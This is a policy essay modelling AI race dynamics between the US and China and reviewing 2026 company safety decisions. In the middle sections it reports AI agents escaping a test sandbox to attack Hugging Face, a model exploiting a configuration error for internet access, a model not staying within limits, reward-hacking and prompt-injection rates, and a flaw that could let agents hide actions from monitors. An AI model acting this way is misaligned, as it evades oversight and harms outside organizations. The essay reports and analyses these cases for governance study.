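A lead of 0.3 makes up for 30% of the slowdown that full precautions would cause. If full precautions took two years, a seven-month lead would be worth about 0.3. Nobody knows how long they would take, and the percentages also depend on the assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If its chance of disaster were only 10%, the follower would skip precautions at almost any level of enmity, and a leader 0.3 ahead could keep a safety level of only 0.3 without being overtaken. The risk of disaster would then be 7%, and halving enmity would no longer reduce it. Developers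 may therefore take fewer precautions when the danger is smaller.

### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. They then compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

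| Teams | Enmity | μ | Know nobody's | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they reduce the leader's margin. The average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so with μ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because extra teams then make it less likely that a weak, reckless one will win. With μ = 6 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

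The paper's most surprising result is that, at high enmity, making every team's capability public usually increases the risk. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader cuts corners if the next team is close behind, and close rivals are much more common than races in which every team is weak. At low enmity and low μ, public knowledge can reduce the risk, as the last row shows, because a weak team may learn that it has a comfortable lead.

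In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. American and Chinese developers know more now, though each can judge the other's progress only by its released models.

### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) extends the model of the race to many rounds of development. Players earn a little in each round and compete for a large prize at the end. Careless players move v times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out all their gains. Players copy whichever strategy is doing better.

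In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two careful players share it equally. Two careless players also share it and get there v times as fast, but each keeps the gains only with probability 1 − p. Both are therefore better off being careful when

(1 − p) × v < 1.

At v = 1.5, that means a setback risk above 33%. But a careless player who meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Careful play spreads through the population only if it does better on average against both types:

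1/2 + 0 > (1 − p) × (v + v/2),

which at v = 1.5 requires a risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would gain if all were careful, yet they copy each other into carelessness. With more than two teams this dilemma covers a wider range of risks, because any group is more likely to include one careless team that wins.

The result is different in a long race. In one of the paper's examples, the prize is 10,000 and the income is 4 a round. Spread over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, but over a million rounds it is worth only 0.01. Steady income then matters most, and careful play does well because a setback would destroy that income. When the risk is low, Han and colleagues even find that players are too careful for their own collective good.

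This suggests that short timelines encourage recklessness more than long ones do, and that a company with large revenues has more to lose from an accident. The thresholds are a poor guide to policy because they are based on the players' own welfare, and people outside the race would be unlikely to accept a 30% risk of disaster so that developers could finish sooner.

### When safer technology makes a race riskier

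Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show why making a dangerous technology safer does not always help. In their model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology safely, unless its rival deploys first.

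In one example with fairly low enmity, the result depends on the chance that the most powerful available version causes a disaster each time a state deploys it:

- Above about 20%, the leader waits while it is ahead, and both states deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both use the powerful version if they draw level.
- Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they can.

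Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% makes each deployment safer but may make the race more dangerous overall, because the states now use a version they were previously afraid to use. Once they are using it, any further safety improvement reduces the overall risk.

Risk compensation is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who are more likely to be using their riskiest technology already. Stafford and colleagues mention autonomous weapons as a possible case of risk compensation. Major militaries have held back from weapons with no human control, partly for fear of mistakes, and a partial improvement in reliability could persuade them to go ahead.

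The paper suggests that researchers keep working on safety but make large improvements before sharing them, or improve a weaker version enough that states choose it over the powerful one. An AI company could similarly release a well-tested small model in place of a larger one, though customers would have to accept less ability.

### How much a small lead decides

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. The probability that the stronger side wins is

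1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap)),

where the gap is the difference in scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a gap of 0.3, the stronger side wins 57% of the time if m = 1, 82% if m = 5 and 95% if m = 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches min(1, Δ/e), so the earlier formula is a special case of this one.

Races are usually more dangerous when the outcome depends less on luck, because cutting corners on safety then does more to increase a side's chance of winning. If the outcome depends almost entirely on luck, neither side has much reason to take risks.

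Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Two rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and compete recklessly. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each side knowing only its own until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Knowing neither side's capabilities is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own.

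The race for the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the American effort became larger and more secretive. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that safety also became a lower priority relative to speed. War would have increased secrecy in any case, so the example is consistent with the model but doesn't test it well.

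How decisive a small advantage is in AI probably depends on the prize. More compute improves models fairly predictably, so a small advantage can decide who has the best model next spring. Whether it would also decide who gains lasting military or economic power is much less clear. Exaggerated claims that victory is near could push developers to act as though the race were more decisive than it is.

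Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that if one state is less concerned about a disaster than the other, both take less care. They expect autocracies to be less concerned than democracies. That may be true of casualties in war, but it would be rash to assume the same about losing control of AI, which would also threaten the Chinese Communist Party's power.

### Close races and lopsided ones

The models differ on whether a larger lead makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a larger lead either reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can also deploy its own technology before it understands the risks. A laggard that is desperate to win and has a technology that might work will take that risk, and the leader may then deploy sooner to finish first. If the laggard catches up, both sides can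 use the safer version.

| Situation | More dangerous race |
|---|---|
| Both know their positions, and the leader is almost sure to win if it cuts enough corners | Close |
| Enmity is moderate, so the laggard prefers to wait | Close |
| The laggard's technology is too weak to have much chance | Close |
| Enmity is high and the laggard has a technology that could win | Lopsided |

Experiments with people provide some evidence that falling behind encourages risk-taking. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which two players choose each round between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and each unsafe choice adds to the chance of losing everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants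 who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's last move. People playing a game have much less at stake than a government does, but the finding supports Stafford and colleagues' view that a laggard can be a danger in its own right.

China is months behind but has models that can already do serious damage, so it resembles the capable laggard. It is less certain that China resembles the desperate laggard, because Beijing has not clearly committed to winning a race to AGI. If Beijing saw an American victory as intolerable, a longer American lead could make the race more dangerous. The size of the gap also affects what the two sides can agree on. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, examines a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. It finds that when the rewards of leading are high,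 such pacts work only for gaps of certain sizes.

Lowering enmity is the safer goal because, in all three models, it either reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged, whatever the size of the lead.

### Models of the American and Chinese race from 2025 and 2026

Newer models put more weight on changes over time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the United States and China as two identical players, each tempted to move before the other. Safety knowledge improves as the players wait, quickly at first and then more slowly, so a player that moves early gives up some safety to avoid moving second. The paper acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also be players, and that the players could speed up safety research by spending more on it.

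In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when rivals would restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance, from a full stop to maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' maximum. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

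Starting level with safety research, the two companies are better off pacing together than racing together when

disaster risk per year ≥ (1 − g) × growth in profits from racing,

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum. Suppose that racing raises both companies' profits by 10% a year and that safety research moves at half the maximum speed. Pacing gives up half of the growth, so it is worthwhile if racing carries an annual disaster risk of about 5% or more.

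Companies with a shared interest in pacing may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies race when risk is low, and that racing can't last when risk is high. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company that speeds up in secret can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A three-month delay between finishing a model and releasing it would therefore make pacing harder even if both sides wanted to slow down.

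Fudenberg and Koh's model is about companies, but they think it might also apply to the United States and China. It might be too pessimistic about the two countries, since the only losses it includes are lost profits, and a government should also care about its citizens. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. But a government may care about relative power in a way that companies don't, and it can hide a project more easily than a company with customers can.

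*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) models the pressure to race as the result of impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. An impatient developer might move faster than the public would want even without a rival, so companies would not necessarily be careful if China dropped out.

### One winner, single players and the cost of safety

Models that assume a single winner overstate the pressure to cut precautions if coming second is tolerable. If China could reach the same capability seven months later without lasting harm, its enmity in the model would be low, and the United States could take full precautions with only a modest lead. Because the evidence for a decisive advantage is weak, this scenario may be closer to the truth than official talk of dominance.

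However, if the loser can also cause a disaster, each side has less reason to be careful, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, this halves the safety level when neither side knows its own capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both sides contribute equally to the risk.

Treating each country as one player hides the race among American companies. OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview's simulated network attack within weeks, while China took more than three months. In the model, a follower one month behind puts as much pressure on the leader as a follower seven months behind if the leader minds losing to the closer one only a seventh as much. A long lead over China gives an American company little room for caution if another American company is about to overtake it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno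 de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed amount of an industry's resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed.

Merging the companies would reduce that pressure, but it would also put more power in fewer hands. The models generally leave out that cost.

Safety work can also help a developer compete. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* pointed out that a system may need to be safe in some respects to work at all. Customers won't pay for an agent that deletes their files, and good security protects a company's lead by making its weights harder to steal. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build products on another company's language model, and finds that competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The company that supplies the language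 model may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive all the benefits.

Competition can improve the kinds of safety that customers notice, but it protects much less against a rare catastrophe, which customers can't check for and which would harm people who never bought the product.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain that the usual case for racing treats the US–China rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They disagree, partly because racing by one side makes the other more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and call the rivalry a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it can trust the other to do the same.

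The difference comes down to whether racing alone is attractive. Take invented payoffs for one side, where d is the chance that racing alone ends in disaster:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 5 × (1 − d) | 2 |

If d is zero, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing pays 5 rather than 4 when the rival holds back and 2 rather than 1 when the rival races. This stops being true once d rises above 20%. At 40%, for example, racing alone pays only 3, so holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

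Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence also make racing dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival might go to war to prevent its development, the developer might lose control of it, and its owner could use it to undermine democracy at home. They conclude that cooperation is achievable and in each country's interest.

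The argument is persuasive for a leader who agrees that the danger is high. A leader who thinks d is 5% will still see a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true figure is 40%. A trust dilemma can also end in a race if neither side can see what the other is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing tends to increase secrecy, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the table, those officials would be giving a very low value to holding back while the rival races.

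### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security rejected the "arms race" label in a 2021 article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race in the usual sense, and that AI is more a general-purpose technology than a weapon. But he warned that countries that believed they were in a race might cut corners on testing.

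The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, which slightly weakens his point about spending, although AI remained a small part of the defense budget. A better reply is that the models don't require an arms race in his sense. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish a competition to build more of an existing weapon from a race to develop a new technology, and their results concern the second. Developers can be under pressure to skip tests even if their countries' armies buy very little AI.

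Scharre's warning about beliefs also fits the models, because a state that wrongly thinks its rival is close and determined to win will choose the same low safety level as one that is right. Han and colleagues suggest that talk of a race, and of how close anyone is to AGI, might strongly influence how developers behave.

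## Whether rivalry has rushed deployment

The models in the previous section predict that developers take fewer precautions when a rival is close and they badly want to beat it. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies sometimes loosened their precautions and sometimes stopped work to tighten them. Competition with China is only one possible reason for haste. Anthropic has closer rivals in California than in Beijing, and a company that delays a model loses sales whether or not China has a good one.

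### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that called for stricter safeguards as its models passed set levels of dangerous ability. The company pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. On February 24, 2026, it published a third version without that pledge.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, its models did well on quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous. Politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth, and one company alone might be unable to put some of the safeguards for stronger models in place. In the policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous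 AI development*, the company warns that if one developer paused and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic didn't mention China in the announcement. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* treats the change as a response to an American competitor, which seems the better explanation. Anthropic used to promise that once its models reached a higher level, its security would be strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing their weights. It now only recommends this to the industry as a whole. A company worried mainly about China would be unlikely to relax that promise, because theft is China's quickest way to catch up.

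The change was also smaller than the headlines suggested. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy already had an escape clause. The clause at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the policy's second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the old commitments were binding.

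Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. For future models, it used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and adopts stricter ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. This is close to the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. With OpenAI so close behind, Anthropic may rarely have a clear lead.

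Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Even so, they came to see it more favorably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and because the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, but it still evaluates most of its own work.

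The first big test came in April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations instead of rushing it out to the public.

### Washington's case against binding rules

President Trump and his allies have used China as an argument against regulation, whether the American lead was large or small. Duncan reports in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, David Sacks complained about state regulations and proposals for federal approval of frontier models, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." In September Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", and that people who wanted them were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Condon (2026) adds in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump considers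 fears about AI overblown.

If people cite both a shrinking lead and a large one as reasons against new rules, the size of the lead probably doesn't decide the matter. An official who thinks the dangers are exaggerated would oppose rules even without a Chinese competitor. Competition with China may still make that position easier to defend in public.

The resistance is mainly federal. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks.

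The same administration also slowed several releases. On June 12, 2026, it barred Anthropic from giving Mythos to foreigners, then lifted the ban on June 30, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess it. The public got the model on July 9. Duncan reports that officials were worried about hackers getting the newest models.

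Fear of a rival can be a reason to delay releasing an AI model, because once a company releases it, foreign hackers can use it and foreign developers can distill it. Mathematical models of racing mostly leave this effect out. They assume that a government afraid of its rival wants to deploy sooner.

### The Pentagon's order to move fast

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has told his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put speed first. In a passage headed "Speed Wins" in his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment means how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend, so he was accepting that some systems would misbehave.

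The memo turns this preference into orders:

- The department must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't set by law.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", a condition that conflicts with Anthropic's restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.
- Leaders of the main projects must report each month on how fast they are deploying AI.

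Hegseth also lists testing and certification among the areas where existing policies delay new systems. Developers usually test a model before releasing it, but mostly for civilian work. A model that occasionally invents a fact may be acceptable for drafting letters. It would be much more dangerous in the memo's "Agent Network" project, which covers everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

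Rivalry between countries explains this case better than commerce does. Hegseth writes of an "AI arms race" and refers to "adversaries" without naming China, but no other adversary has comparable AI. He also complained about slow procurement and having to use models that were months or years old. The memo is better evidence of what the department's leaders will tolerate than of what its troops use, because many military AI projects never get past the prototype stage.

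The Chinese army's record is much harder to judge because the army seldom publishes orders like this one. China's 2019 defense white paper predicted that AI would change warfare, and Kitsch Liao's account of the army suggests a similar interest in speed. Neither shows whether Chinese commanders would accept an unreliable model for the sake of speed, or how quickly their units receive new models.

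### How soon Chinese companies release their models

Chinese companies have a reputation for releasing models soon after training them. The reputation may be deserved, but the companies rarely disclose when training ended, so the usual delay is unknown. The best evidence is indirect. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found results it could match to a specific model for 31 (3.6%), and results for only nine of those were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

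Those figures are very low, but they cover only published results, and the companies may have tested other models privately. The 857 models probably include many minor versions that developers anywhere might not report on separately. SemiAnalysis also counted only Chinese companies. Zhipu's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights is stronger evidence, because it was apparently the first delay that a Chinese developer had publicly attributed to safety.

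When Chinese companies hurry, the main reason is probably commercial. The start-ups need new models to impress investors, and they compete with one another as well as with American companies. ByteDance's ban on distillation suggests that the technology giants are under less pressure.

### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment when the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Duncan reports that Hugging Face's staff turned to a Chinese model for their defense after the safeguards in commercial AI tools hindered them.

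The failure hurt OpenAI too. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company says it paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If OpenAI had skimped on isolation to save time, it later lost much of that time. No public evidence shows that it skimped because of a rival, and an ordinary engineering mistake could have had the same result.

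In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, its engineers had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports.

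The two pauses together lasted about 25 days. Even if they had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, at the frontier's usual pace they would have cost

14 × 25/365 ≈ 1 point

on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than the margin of error in Kimi K3's score. The delay to the largest training run may have cost more. With Chinese models at least five months behind, OpenAI could afford this easily. Its lead over other American companies was much smaller, so the pauses are stronger evidence against the idea that domestic competition always wins.

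Anthropic stopped some work too. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses weren't necessarily acts of selflessness. Accidents had made caution commercially sensible, and lawmakers were threatening both companies with new rules.

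### Models that companies held back

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that by December an independent company was publishing test results for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The delay to OpenAI's public releases therefore probably lasted no more than about two months. It still put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because customers could go to Anthropic or Google in the meantime.

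Companies also restricted their strongest hacking models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). Both companies could still sell versions with safeguards to everyone else, so these restrictions cost them less than withholding the models altogether would have.

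The Chinese government has been more willing than the US government to regulate AI services. Since 2023, Chinese companies have needed a security assessment before offering most chatbots to the public. New rules on AI services that imitate human companionship took effect on July 15, 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents in response. The Chinese government was evidently willing to slow down popular products during the race.

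But these rules do little about the most dangerous capabilities. Moonshot could still publish K3's weights 12 days after the July rules took effect. According to ABC News, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September about deepfakes and "political rumors" as well as cyberattacks, and warned that hostile forces could use AI against the country's political system. Many of the Chinese rules concern what ordinary users see and how they behave, so a company can follow them and still train a model that is very good at hacking.

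### Published safety practice compared

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on the American school scale from A to F. The institute campaigns for more caution in AI, but seven outside researchers and governance experts set the grades, using public information and the companies' own answers. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. These are the grades by subject, leaving out the French company Mistral:

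| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− | all F |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F | C− to D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D | D− to F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | all F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F | D− to F |
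| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D | D to D− |

The three leading American companies scored higher than the Chinese ones in every subject. But xAI, which is also American, got a failing grade overall, as did DeepSeek. On current harms, two of the three Chinese companies beat Meta and xAI, possibly helped by China's content rules. The index also favors companies that disclose more. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, and reviewers can't give credit for tests they don't know about.

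Comparing how models behave depends less on what companies disclose. Gray Swan, an American AI safety start-up, launched a tracker in December 2026 that covers 17 benchmarks. One tests for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open-weight models from China's Zhipu and Moonshot and America's Nvidia were among the worst, according to iAfrica.

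Another benchmark tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. At least one of 15 attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's open models. Both companies are American, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how safely a particular model behaves.

None of this shows that racing caused the Chinese companies' weaker published practice. They have less money and computing power to spend on tests, and until recently the best Chinese models could do less damage. American practice also worsened in some respects. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute found leading companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models improved.

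### Who decides, and the White House accord

Very few people made the decisions described here. OpenAI's leaders decided when training was safe enough to resume. Officials denied foreigners access to Mythos for 18 days, and one cabinet member decided how much unreliability the American military should accept. Outsiders could rarely check the reasons for these decisions. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

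The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with six technology leaders on September 29, 2026, would give outsiders a larger role. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Each company agreed to do four things:

- monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and make sure that they don't hack systems in unintended ways;
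- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator make the same check;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. None of the four commitments sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training or delay a release, or obliges it to publish what the auditor finds. The signatories did agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI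 Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Outside audits could still do some good. METR and Redwood have shown that outsiders can find flaws a company hasn't fixed, and a board that has read about such a flaw will find it harder to ignore. But each company can choose its own auditor and decide how to respond. The accord would also do little to relieve the pressure to move fast, since a company that delays a model has no assurance that the other five will wait, and Chinese developers aren't part of the accord.

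### Why it is hard to blame China

The public record may make developers look more careful than they are. Companies announce pauses, sometimes because an accident has forced them to, but have no reason to announce that they cut a test short. Counting pauses and rushed releases would therefore prove little.

Timing offers a slightly better test. The release of Kimi K3 on July 16 cut China's measured lag by about three months. If fear of China had been the main influence on American companies, we would expect them to have become less careful afterwards. Instead, within eleven weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training and OpenAI shelved a model. But the Hugging Face attack happened that same month, which makes the result hard to interpret. The companies might have hurried without the attack, or paused for longer if K3 had been less capable.

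Internal company records would be much better evidence. If they showed that an American company moved up a launch or dropped a test just after a Chinese release, and that its managers gave that release as the reason, rivalry with China would be a convincing explanation. The same behavior after an OpenAI or Google release would point to domestic competition. Without such records, the case that rivalry with China rushed deployment is weak for the companies and strongest for the Pentagon, whose leaders put the argument in writing.

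China may still influence the companies indirectly. American officials cite China when they resist federal rules that would bind every American developer. Without such rules, a careful company has to worry about less careful ones, which was Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge. Part of what looks like competition between Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore come from rivalry with China, though how large a part depends on whether Washington would have passed strict rules if there were no Chinese rival.

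## How the race could lead to sabotage or war

A government that fears losing the race can also try to hold its rival back by hacking or bombing its data centers, or by going to war. Such an attack is preventive if it aims to stop the rival from becoming stronger, and preemptive if it aims to strike first when the rival seems about to attack.

### Why a rising power's promises are hard to believe

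War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments in a dispute could nearly always do better by dividing what they disagree about than by fighting over it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why sensible leaders sometimes fight anyway. One reason is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can't make a believable promise not to use its future strength, because no court or police force could enforce it.

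Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, such as the income from an oilfield. One state is declining, so it would win a war with probability q1 now but only q2 later. Fighting costs the declining state c, and the winner keeps the prize from then on.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 2·q1 − c, because a win gives it the prize in both periods. If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1, which the rising state might hand over to avoid a war. In the second period the rising state will offer only what its opponent could get by fighting at that point, which is q2 − c. The declining state therefore attacks if

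2·q1 − c > 1 + q2 − c.

With q1 = 0.7 and c = 0.1, the choice depends on how far its chances will fall:

| Chance of winning later (q2) | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Either |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Attack |

Both states would prefer a deal to war even in the last row. If the rising state left its opponent 0.35 in the second period, the opponent would get 1.35 by waiting, which is more than the 1.3 it would get by fighting now. The rising state would keep 0.65, while a war now would bring it 0.6 minus its costs. But once the rising state is stronger, it needs to offer only 0.1 to avoid a war, and both sides know this in advance.

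The cost of war cancels out of this condition, which is unrealistic. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gets a more useful result by assuming that war permanently destroys a share d of whatever is at stake. If the two states are patient and will be rivals for a long time, the declining one attacks when its chance of winning is about to drop, in a single period, by more than d/(1 − d):

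| Share that war destroys | Drop in the chance of winning that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 11 percentage points |
| 25% | more than 33 points |
| 33% | more than 50 points |
| 50% | none is large enough |

The speed of a shift in power matters because the rising state can make up for a slow shift with a series of small concessions, but can't do so if most of the shift comes at once.

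In this account, war can start even when neither side misjudges the other or is unusually aggressive. Fearon argues that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, though it may not expect an attack. German leaders in 1914, for example, worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could hardly have made a believable promise to hold back. Fearon thinks this made Germany much more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself.

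### Who might attack whom

A sudden shift in power toward the United States might give China a reason to go to war before it becomes relatively weaker. Suppose that an American company automates its research and officials in Beijing conclude that the United States will have overwhelming new weapons within two years. Washington could promise to use the technology only for defense, but nobody could enforce the promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that this creates a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. A steady gap between American and Chinese models doesn't create the same incentive, because China's position next year would look much like its position today.

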